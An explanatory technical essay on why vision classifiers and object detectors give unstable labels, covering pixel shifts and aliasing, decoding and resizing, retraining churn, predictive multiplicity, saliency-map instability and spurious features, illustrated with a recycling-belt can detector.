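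In *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, Jamwal (2026) tested models that label every pixel in drone video, for example as "road" or "building". With the main model, 30.25% of pixels changed label between consecutive sampled frames, averaged over five scenes. Because the drone's movement brings different ground under each pixel, Jamwal also used depth measurements and camera positions to match the same ground in both frames, and 26.24% of the labels still changed.

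Agreement scores can overstate stability when each object is observed only a few times. In the same work, Jamwal combined the labels for each small block of the scene over time and found an average agreement of 0.957 out of 1. But the average block had been observed only 1.51 times, and a block observed once automatically scores 1. A belt detector that usually detects each can once before losing it would also look very stable on this measure.

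### One-pixel shifts

Many things change at once between video frames, so researchers have also tested still images shifted by a single pixel. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) ran this test on six trained classifiers with 1,000 photographs. When they cropped each photograph in the ordinary way and moved the crop one pixel diagonally, the three classifiers from one software library changed their top label in 6% to 7% of cases. When they instead shrank the photograph, placed it on a larger background and moved it by one pixel, the rate approached 30% for some classifiers.

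The 30% figure comes from pictures unlike the classifiers' training images, so it probably overstates the problem for a detector trained on frames from its own camera. In the milder test, moving the crop by one pixel changed the top label's probability by about 0.04 on average in those three classifiers. A drop of that size would still take a can with a score of 0.52 below the threshold.

These results are surprising because a sliding filter ought to handle movement well. If the can moves one pixel to the right, the filter's output moves one pixel to the right, and adding up the outputs over the whole image gives the same total as before. But the total can change when the network shrinks its intermediate grids to save computation, usually by keeping every second value, because fine detail can fall between the values it keeps. Engineers call the resulting distortion aliasing, and it can also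 make wheels in films seem to turn backwards.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with eight numbers:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max-pooling, a common shrinking step, takes the larger number from each pair. The pairs here are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the result is 0, 1, 0, 1. If the pattern shifts by one place, with the end wrapping around to the beginning, every pair contains a 0 and a 1, and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The total doubles from 2 to 4, although the pattern has only shifted.

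Zhang's remedy is to blur the values before discarding any. Taking the larger number at every position, rather than at every second one, gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Each value then becomes a weighted average of itself (half) and its two neighbours (a quarter each). Keeping every second value now gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original pattern and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one, and both add up to 3.

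The gain was modest in a real network. With blurring, ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points more often, depending on the strength of the blur. Its accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which Zhang had not expected. Azulay and Weiss call blurring a partial solution at best. Training on shifted copies also falls short, because the network learns to ignore shifts only for images similar to its training images.

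When a network shrinks its grid in several steps, the shrink factors multiply. One of the classifiers that Azulay and Weiss tested reduces its grid by a factor of 60 in each direction, so its output is certain to match exactly for only one shift in 3,600. YOLO26's 8,400 candidate boxes correspond to grids of 80, 40 and 20 cells a side. A cell in the coarsest grid covers 32 pixels of the resized image, or 96 pixels of the original belt frame, so a can that moves by anything other than a multiple of 96 pixels lands differently on that grid.

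Transformers have the same weakness because they cut the image into patches at fixed positions, so a small movement changes the contents of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that a small vision transformer gave the same label in 83.7% of tests after a random whole-pixel shift and in 82.0% after a half-pixel shift. A version redesigned to limit aliasing throughout the network was equally accurate and gave the same label in about 99% of tests for both kinds of shift. When the researchers searched for the worst whole-pixel shift of each image, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for the ordinary transformer and from 70.5% to 69.9% for the redesigned one.

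They also tested an older remedy, from *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020). The network selects which set of values to keep based on the values themselves, instead of always keeping those at even positions, so the selection moves with the object. This gave perfect agreement for whole-pixel shifts but only 87.5% for half-pixel shifts. The half-pixel figure is more relevant to a can on a belt, which does not move in whole pixels.

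The tests of these two redesigned networks make the problem easier because pixels that leave one side of the image come back in on the other, whereas a real camera brings new content in at the edge. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a slight turn of the camera and found that shifting the view by one pixel could significantly change the internal representation of about 40% of test images in two large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Models designed to withstand wrap-around shifts still failed on 11% of images. Shifman and Weiss's own method brought the rate below 5% but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

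There is less evidence for detectors. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) tested several designs and found that all of them were sensitive to a one-pixel shift and that no remedy removed the effect completely. Those designs predate YOLO26. To test a current detector, an operator can shift a few hundred saved frames by one pixel and count how many detected cans appear or disappear.

### One saved file, two pixel grids

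An operator may save a frame in which the detector missed the can, then run the same model on a laptop and find that it detects the can in that frame. The file is identical, but the two computers may have decoded it into different pixels.

The JPEG standard does not require decoders to produce identical values, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out. Decoders rebuild the picture by reversing a mathematical transform, and according to *SysNoise*, some libraries use a faster version that slightly reduces image quality. In the benchmark's tests, accuracy dropped when a model trained with one decoder received images from another.

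Resizing can make a much larger difference. When software shrinks a belt frame from 1,920 pixels across to 640, each new pixel replaces a block of nine old ones. Some programs average the whole block. Others interpolate between the old pixels nearest to the new pixel's centre. At exactly this scale, the centre falls on the middle pixel of the block, so these programs ignore the other eight. Suppose the can has a bright rim (220) one pixel wide against a dark belt (60), and the rim runs down the middle of the block. Averaging gives 113 and interpolation gives 220. If the rim moves over by one pixel, averaging still gives 113, but interpolation gives 60. This is aliasing again, and it happens before the image reaches the network.

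Decoding and resizing need separate tests, because either could hide the effect of the other. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) describes a version of the ImageNet photographs made with three decoders and six resizing methods, in which one step stays fixed while the other varies. The dataset stores the finished pixel grids rather than JPEG files, so different software can't decode them differently. Saving the frames at the belt as pixel grids would show whether the laptop disagrees because of the pixels or because of the model.

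A detector may flicker more if its supplier trains it with one decoder and resizing method and installs it with another. The scores of many cans may then be closer to the threshold than they were in the supplier's tests, and ordinary camera noise is enough to move them across it. A fixed decoder and resizing method do not cause flicker by themselves, since they treat every frame the same way.

### Why the direction of a change matters

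Two changes of the same size can affect the score very differently. For a small change to the image, the change in the logit is roughly

Δz ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

where d is the change in each pixel value and s is the slope, the amount by which the logit rises when that value goes up by one. The slopes can be positive or negative.

Suppose the resized can covers 50 by 20 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 3,000 numbers, and every slope is either +0.0015 or −0.0015. If noise moves each number up or down by one at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical total is 0.0015 times the square root of 3,000, or about 0.08, which is just enough to bring the can's logit from 0.08 to zero.

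Now suppose someone who knows the slopes lowers each number with a positive slope by one and raises each number with a negative slope by one. Every change lowers the logit, so together they reduce it by 0.0015 × 3,000 = 4.5, and the score falls from 0.52 to 0.01. In both cases, each pixel value changes by one step out of 255, and a person would see no difference.

An image that somebody has altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Tung and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that a network classified correctly with 0.9 confidence, and an altered copy that the network classifies as a 4 with the same confidence. The formula assumes that the network's slopes are constant, which is only approximately true, but it explains why a network with thousands of inputs can be sensitive to changes too small to see. It does not explain which features give rise to those slopes.

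Changes in a real video fall somewhere between random noise and a deliberate attack. A longer exposure raises most pixels together, and a small movement changes all the pixels along an edge in a regular pattern, so the effects of these pixel changes may add up rather than cancel. A camera does not search for the most harmful change, so Paul and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call it an "unintentional adversary". Azulay and Weiss applied the same shift to every image, without searching for the most harmful one. Training a classifier to resist attacks also helps little with video. In tests by Shankar and colleagues, a classifier trained this way was only about three points steadier than others of similar accuracy.

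### Steadying the output, and what that hides

Since the belt system sees each can in many frames, it need not rely on any single one. A simple remedy is to use separate thresholds for appearing and disappearing, known as hysteresis. Another is to let recent frames vote. For six frames of the same can, the results might be:

| Frame | Score | One threshold at 0.50 | Appears at 0.55, disappears below 0.45 | At least three of the last five frames above 0.50 |
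|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | can | can | nothing |
| 2 | 0.48 | nothing | can | nothing |
| 3 | 0.52 | can | can | nothing |
| 4 | 0.49 | nothing | can | nothing |
| 5 | 0.53 | can | can | can |
| 6 | 0.44 | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Voting across frames removes brief errors but does little to steady the label when the score hovers around the threshold. It also adds a delay. At 60 frames a second, three frames take 50 milliseconds, during which a belt moving at half a metre a second travels 25 millimetres. A sorting line can tolerate this if the designer allows for it.

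Both methods need a tracker to match each box in one frame to the same object's box in the next. The tracker predicts where each object should be and matches that prediction with a new detection. If the detector finds nothing, the tracker can report the predicted box instead. Taherin and colleagues allow this for at most two consecutive frames on which the detector runs, and only if the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. When they tried five or eight frames, accuracy fell because boxes stayed on screen after the predictions were out of date. At the belt, for example, the system could keep reporting a can after a worker had lifted it off.

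Flicker can also inflate a count, because a simple tracker treats an object that disappears and returns as a new one. On one road video with 29 real objects, the tracker that Paul and colleagues used counted 157. After they retrained the last part of the detector on 34,000 video frames, which took less than an hour and a half, the count fell to 94, still more than three times the true number.

The sign-recognition system of Mishra and colleagues combines all three methods. It tracks each sign, takes the most common of the last five labels, and locks that label if it has occurred at least three times with enough confidence. Another label can replace it only by winning the vote with clearly higher confidence. Adding the lock reduced the rate of label changes between consecutive observations from 2.23% to 0.69% and raised accuracy from 65.2% to 75.3%.

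A more stable label isn't always more accurate, though. When the researchers removed the voting and locked the first confident label instead, the label changed less often than with voting alone (1.24% against 2.23%), but accuracy was lower (62.6% against 65.2%). The system had locked early mistakes and kept them even when later labels were correct. Adding the tracking, locking and filtering rules to a different recogniser also reduced its accuracy, from 72.9% to 67.0%, partly because one filter relabelled many of its boxes.

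Correcting the image can have the same effect. In 2022, Tung and colleagues found that adjusting brightness and contrast made all four of their detectors slightly more consistent but three of them slightly less accurate. Their consistency formula gives a perfect score to a detector that never finds anything.

On the belt, a loose jar lid that scores 0.57 as "can" in its first frame would keep that label until its score fell below 0.45, and the operator would see a steady box with no sign that the label was uncertain. Without smoothing, the label might have flickered and alerted the operator. The system should therefore store the raw score for every frame alongside the smoothed label, and somebody should check a sample of the steady labels against the objects.

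## Retrained models that disagree about the same image

Suppose the supplier retrains the belt detector with the same images, code and settings as last year, and the new version is exactly as accurate as the old one. On the saved frame where the old version gave the can a score of 0.57, the new version gives it 0.46 and reports nothing. Each version gives the same score every time it runs on that frame, so the difference comes from training, not from camera noise or rounding in the finished model.

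### How training amplifies tiny differences

Two training runs usually differ in their starting weights, the order of the images, and the random crops and flips. The graphics processor may also round differently. Even a rounding error, which rarely matters in a finished model, changes the weights during training. This changes the next correction, and so on for tens of thousands of steps.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured each cause separately. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and gave each source of randomness its own seed, a number that fixes a random sequence. To isolate the starting weights, for example, they trained 100 networks, changing only the seed for the weights each time. Rounding has no seed, so they could only switch the deterministic mode of cuDNN,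 Nvidia's neural network library, on or off. Accuracy was about 90% throughout.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random crops and flips | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
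| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the four causes had independent effects that added up, the standard deviation with all four together would be about 0.47. It was 0.26, hardly more than with any one cause alone.

The last row explains why. Changing one bit might turn a weight of −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. The accuracy of two networks that initially differed only in this way was 0.18 percentage points apart after one pass through the training images, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training both were about 90% accurate, but they had become different networks. Any change to the weights starts the same process, so fixing every seed does almost nothing to reduce the variation if rounding is left uncontrolled. In networks with no hidden layer, a one-bit change altered none of the labels they gave to test images, but a single hidden layer was enough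 to make training unstable.

On ImageNet, two runs of an 18-layer network disagreed on 20.7% of images with every cause of variation active and on 20.6% after a one-bit change. The two rates were further apart for handwritten digits, an easy task, at 0.56% and 0.30%.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about when training is most sensitive, probably because they tested different things. Summers and Dinneen kept all randomness off for the first 50 passes, then switched one source on for the rest of training. The final networks still varied nearly as much as if it had been on from the start. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made a single change to one of two identical copies of a network, then trained both identically. Changing one weight early in training made the copies diverge, but the effect dropped off quickly when the change came later. A brief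 disturbance therefore matters mainly at the start of training, while continuing randomness can still have a large effect when it begins much later.

Kwok and colleagues also found that pretrained networks, already trained on other data, are orders of magnitude more stable than networks that start from random weights. This should help a supplier who adapts a pretrained detector to the belt. However, they compared the networks' weights, losses and internal representations, not their labels.

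### Equal accuracy, different labels

Churn is the share of examples whose label changes between two versions of a model:

churn = images with different labels / all images

Suppose two versions sort 1,000 frames into "can" and "no can", and each is 95% accurate, so each makes 50 mistakes. If they make the same 50 mistakes, they agree on every frame and churn is 0%. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 100 frames and churn is 10%. With k shared mistakes, they disagree on 100 − 2k frames.

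Churn is often close to the error rate, here 5%. This holds when the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning, for example, that 30% of the frames that 30% of runs label "can" really do show one. For such a frame, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A single run is wrong with the same probability, 0.3 × 0.7 for a false "can" plus 0.7 × 0.3 for a missed one. The CIFAR-10 networks fit this well, with 10.0% errors and 10.7% disagreement. The ImageNet networks were wrong on 28.1% of images but disagreed on only 20.7%, so they shared more of their mistakes than calibrated runs would.

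Suppliers often retrain with new images, which adds another source of churn. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained classifiers on random resamples of nine chemistry datasets. Accuracy differed between two versions by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but 8.0% to 21.8% of labels changed. Leaving a single example out of the training data can also change predictions. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, found that when they did this, at least two networks disagreed for 3.4% of test pictures of clothing and 4.2% of test images of colon tissue. Changing the random seed gave 6.1% and 3.7%.

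### When the data do not determine one model

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described training processes like these as underspecified, meaning that many different models fit the data and the training goal equally well. The belt detector from one training run may rely mostly on a can's rim, and the detector from another mostly on the wet rubber around it. Both may be 95% accurate on frames from that belt but disagree about a can on a dry patch.

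Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that perform about equally well give different labels to the same input. Under the formal definition in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026), the models' performance may differ by no more than one chosen amount, and their predictions must differ by more than another.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured multiplicity in medical images with more recent networks, including ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. For each of 20 combinations of network and dataset, they trained 50 copies of a pretrained network that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The copies were not unanimous on 1.2% of test images with ConvNeXt on blood cells, and on 50% with EfficientNet on breast ultrasound. These percentages are not comparable with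 churn between two versions, because one copy that differs from the other 49 is enough for an image to count. They show that starting from a pretrained network doesn't guarantee stable labels, especially with little data, as in the ultrasound set, which had only 546 training images.

Whether all these copies were "equally valid" depends on the test. Lockfisch and colleagues could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the best in their group by comparing confidence intervals for accuracy. A more sensitive test, which compares two networks image by image, showed many more differences. On the abdominal scans used for testing, only 12.2% of the other ConvNeXt copies were indistinguishable from the best one. That comparison is somewhat harsh because they picked the best copy after seeing the results.

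More accurate models tended to agree more. On breast ultrasound, a larger EfficientNet raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of images with unanimous labels by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and overall stability barely changed, though different images became unstable.

### Does the variation matter?

Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, argues that variation between training runs is largely harmless. Across 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10, the best network scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst on the test images. To check whether the higher-scoring networks were better in general, Jordan split the test images in half. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that, on an unlimited supply of similar images, accuracy would vary between runs with a standard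 deviation of 0.033 points.

The gains and losses cancel because a run's mistake on one image is almost independent of its mistakes on others. For two classes, Jordan shows that the variance of the measured error rate across runs is roughly the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. With a 5% error rate and 1,000 test images, the standard deviation is √(0.05/2000), or 0.5 percentage points. A supplier therefore has little reason to prefer a run that scored 95.4% to one that scored 95.0%.

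Differences between retrained models cancel out less on images unlike the training data. For a thousand ImageNet networks, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same classes. New lamps or a different-coloured belt could have a similar effect, and testing on the supplier's frames wouldn't reveal it.

A patient gets one diagnosis, and Lockfisch and colleagues object that a random seed can determine which one. They acknowledge Creel and Hellman's argument that isolated arbitrary decisions are not wrong unless some other right requires consistency, but they think patients have such rights, including informed consent and evidence-based treatment. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) also reports that the instability of predictions typically varies across a population, so some people's results depend on chance much more than others'.

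Jordan's evidence is strong on which run to install, but it doesn't support calling the variation "harmless" in general. An operator who only counts cans can ignore the variation, because a can missed in one place is offset by one found in another. But it matters when an operator asks why the detector missed a particular can. If an equally accurate version found that can in the same pixels, the can's glare or crushed rim is only part of the reason, and a complete explanation must also include something about the version that missed it.

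### Retrained models and their saliency maps

If two versions of a classifier rely on different features, their saliency maps may differ too. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022), in *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, trained a small classifier on 2,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They fixed every seed and requested deterministic arithmetic, so training repeated exactly on any one machine. On two different machines, the same code produced completely different weights, with accuracies of 84.9% and 83.6%. One network labelled a photograph of a chow-chow as a dog with 88% probability, and the other labelled it as a cat with 76%. Their saliency maps also differed, but this is weak evidence about explanations because the researchers compared the maps by eye and the maps were for different labels.

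Black and colleagues prove that two models' saliency maps can differ even when the models give every image the same label. Many saliency maps use the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, and labels put few limits on slopes. For example, a model might report "can" whenever a brightness b exceeds 100, using the score b − 100. A second model could use 300 − b above 100 and −b − 1 below it, with a steep rise joining the two. The two scores have the same sign at every brightness, so the labels are identical, but the slopes have opposite signs almost everywhere. Black and colleagues construct such a model but don't show that training would produce one.

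They compared maps from trained networks using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, and the results were mixed. For colon tissue, maps of the same image from networks with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.82, against 0.18 for maps of different images from one network. For clothing, the figures were 0.25 and 0.50, so changing the seed altered the map more than changing the picture did. Both sets of networks were about 92% accurate, so unstable maps can't be detected from accuracy.

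Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced an explanation map. They defined consistency as 1 when the classifier did no better than chance and 0 when it was always right. Chest X-ray networks that differed only in their random seed scored about 0.33 with one explanation method and 0.20 with another. These scores show that the maps differ systematically, but not by how much, since a faint difference in one corner of every map would be enough to identify the network.

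Explanation maps seem to vary less between retrained models when retraining can change only part of the network. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, froze pretrained networks and trained only a small final part of each, ten times for each design, to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. Maps from the same design were typically stable, but maps from different designs agreed only weakly, even when the designs predicted the ratings equally well. Summaries of many maps may also be more stable than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) acknowledges that individual maps can vary with the seed, but reports that its correlations between sets of maps stayed stable for two network designs.

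### Reducing the disagreement

The simplest remedy is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 tests, disagreement fell from 10.7% between single networks to 6.9% between ensembles of two, 4.1% between ensembles of five and 2.0% between ensembles of twenty. Training twenty networks takes twenty times as much computation as training one, so they also tried averaging five snapshots from a single training run, which gave 6.1%. Averaging over flipped and cropped copies of each test image as well lowered this to 4.6%, but required more computation for each prediction.

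An ensemble can also decline to answer. Black and colleagues let the networks vote and report the winning label only if such a lopsided vote would be unlikely when the top two labels are equally likely to get each vote. With ten networks, a split at least as lopsided as 9–1 would then have a probability of about 2%, which is below their 5% limit, so the ensemble reports the label. For 8–2 the probability is 11%, so it abstains. In their tests, ensembles of ten never gave conflicting labels, and they abstained on 5.9% of clothing images and 3.2% of colon images. At the belt, a person could check the frames on which the ensemble abstains. But networks can also agree on a wrong label. Lockfisch and colleagues found X-rays that the networks consistently misclassified, and a vote would not flag those.

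The remedy also has to match the cause of the disagreement. In the chemistry tests, averaging networks trained on the same resample did not reliably reduce the churn from new data. Averaging five networks trained on different resamples cut it by 40% to 54% without loss of accuracy. Prastalo and Jablonka then trained two networks together on different resamples, with an extra term in the loss that penalises differences between their outputs. This reduced churn by a median of 45% compared with averaging two networks. Their datasets were small and contained no images, so a belt detector might benefit less.

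Another approach trains the new version to imitate the installed one, which keeps predicted labels steady but may preserve old mistakes. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) instead correct training labels that no good model can reproduce and adjust models where they disagree or show a local bias. They can then condense the result into a single interpretable model.

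*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes that when several models are equally accurate, developers can select one by another criterion, such as robustness, without giving up accuracy. For example, the supplier could train ten detectors and install the one that misses the fewest cans on dry rubber.

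## Altering images to find out what a classifier relies on

The most direct way to apply the dependence test is to alter the image and run the detector again. If painting out a can's rim lowers the score from 0.57 to 0.30, the output depends on something in the altered pixels, because the weights and every other pixel are the same.

When an edit lowers a classifier's score, it is hard to tell why. Painting out the rim also leaves a flat patch that no camera would record, and the score may fall because of the patch. Researchers still disagree about which features classifiers use, partly because every way of removing a feature adds something else.

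### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make images whose shape and texture came from different categories, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these images, covering 16 categories, to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

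The training images strongly affect whether a classifier relies on shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. When an image's shape and texture suggested different labels, this network chose the shape 81% of the time. Training on both the repainted and the ordinary images, then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones, also produced a better starting point for an object detector, raising its mean average precision on a standard benchmark from 70.7% to 75.1%.

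Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the repainted pictures kept some of the second object's colours and contours, and that its texture covered the background as well as the first object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, they object that putting two features in conflict shows which one a model favours, but not which one it needs in an ordinary photograph.

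They therefore weakened one feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up the parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

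| | 3×3 tiles shuffled | 6×6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

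Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts, rather than on texture. The comparison is not quite fair, because the edits differ in strength. By their measures, a typical smoothing setting left 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The shuffle also adds straight seams. However, a further test that weakened two features at once supports their conclusion. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour.

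Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with many small bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Both sets of results fit a network that recognises small local patterns and makes little use of their arrangement. Older convolutional networks with basic training now seem to depend on small details more than people do. The stronger claim that convolutional networks favour texture by nature does not hold, because the same ResNet-50 design gave very different results after different training, and several newer models come close to human results.

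A model can be about as accurate as a person while using different features. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes people and models made on distorted photographs, using 65 combinations of distortion type and strength. Models trained on both images and text made the most consistently human-like mistakes, but overall no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

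These results don't show what the belt detector relies on. Burgert and colleagues found that the same network design depended more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite photographs. A detector trained on images of crushed metal under factory lamps could differ from all of these networks.

### Backgrounds, tags and borders

The wet patch of belt from the first section is a background that predicts the label. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much classifiers use such backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and separated each object from its background. Networks trained only on the backgrounds labelled 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

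That result shows that backgrounds contain useful information, but an ordinary classifier might not use it. To test whether one does, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a new background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of those with a background from another picture of the same class, and 76.3% of those with a background from a random class. Only the difference between the last two figures, 6.0 percentage points, measures the effect of a misleading background. Accuracy fell by 13.9 points even when the new background suited the object, so much of that drop probably came from cutting and pasting. An experimenter who didn't test same-class backgrounds could have attributed the whole 19.9-point drop to the change of background.

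Misleading backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points in the five networks trained on ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points in five networks trained only on the nine classes. When the researchers searched for the worst background for each object, they found one that changed the answer to the background's class for 87.5% of objects. The average drop in accuracy is a better guide to ordinary use than this worst-case result.

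Training can reduce this dependence. A network trained on images of objects with random backgrounds was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than one trained on the original photographs, and it scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone. It was somewhat less accurate on the original photographs, where the background helps identify the object.

A spurious feature can also be something nobody meant to include in the picture. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues studied a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures had a source tag in the corner. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures came from the photo site Flickr, where photographers had often added copyright marks to horse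 photographs, and the benchmark's organisers and users overlooked the tags for years.

After a heatmap led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the tag, they edited pictures to check whether the classifier relied on it. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's score for "horse", which shows that it had relied on the tag in those pictures. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse", even though the car was clearly visible.

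The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique, although people often describe it as a neural network. Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network trained on the same photographs. That network had a different spurious feature. It recognised aeroplanes by the padding, often plain blue, that the software added at the borders to make the photographs square. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

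The belt software pads its frames too. If every training frame came from one camera, the padding would be the same with and without a can, so it couldn't help predict the label. But if the supplier added photographs of cans from another source, and those photographs had a different shape, their padding would differ and could help predict the label.

### Confident labels on unrecognisable fragments

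A classifier may also need very little of the picture. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a classifier confident. Formally, they sought a minimal set S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where f_c is the probability of the label c, x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked, and τ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 0.99. A masked pixel takes the average value over all images, which should give the classifier as little information as possible.

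The resized can covers 50 by 20 pixels, so the engineer would first mask each of its 1,000 pixels in turn, running the detector each time. The engineer would then permanently mask the pixel whose loss reduced the score least, and repeat the process with the remaining 999 until every pixel was masked. This would take about half a million runs. The engineer would then restore the pixels, starting with the last one masked, until the score passed τ. For large photographs, Carter and colleagues saved time by using the slopes of the score to rank all the pixels at once and masking many at each step.

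On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the classifiers needed less than 5% of the pixels on average to stay 99% confident. A ResNet20 given only the best 5% of pixels from each test image was right on 92.48% of the images, almost the same as its accuracy on whole images (92.52%). With a random 5%, it did no better than guessing. Four people labeling a sample of the selected fragments were right 19.2% of the time, although people label about 94% of the whole images correctly.

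On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed about 9% of an image to stay 90% confident, and the pixels it needed were often near the borders. For a pizza they lay on the plate and table, for a panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the classifier is confident although the remaining pixels show nothing a person would count as evidence.

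Such fragments are sufficient for the label, but that doesn't show that the classifier relies on them in the whole picture. One image can contain many sufficient fragments, and the two search methods did find different ones. The search also looks for the pixels that best preserve the score on an almost blank image, which is unlike anything in the training data. If 50 scattered pixels keep the can's score high, the rim may still have produced most of the score in the original image. Masking those 50 pixels and keeping the rest would test that.

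To check whether the fragments were informative to more than one network, Carter and colleagues trained new networks using only the selected 5% of each training image. The new networks reached 92.49% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. The researchers take this as evidence that the fragments contain real statistical patterns. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the first network's answer guided the choice of pixels. A new network could learn to infer that answer from the choice itself, for instance from which positions are still visible. Choosing pixels at random avoids this problem, and networks trained on a random 5% of each image still reached about 50% accuracy, five times the rate for guessing.

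The fragments also transferred badly between networks trained on whole images. One ResNet18 labelled 94.8% of its own fragments correctly, but a second ResNet18 with different starting weights labelled only 25.8% of them correctly. This fits the evidence from retraining that equally accurate networks can rely on different things.

Two remedies helped somewhat. Ensembles needed larger fragments than their individual members did. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing also enlarged the fragments. It raised ResNet20's accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.5 points. In MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter blames the datasets more than the networks and suggests photographing training objects against uninformative backgrounds. A belt supplier could do this more easily than most,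 by placing cans and other waste on the same clean belt.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

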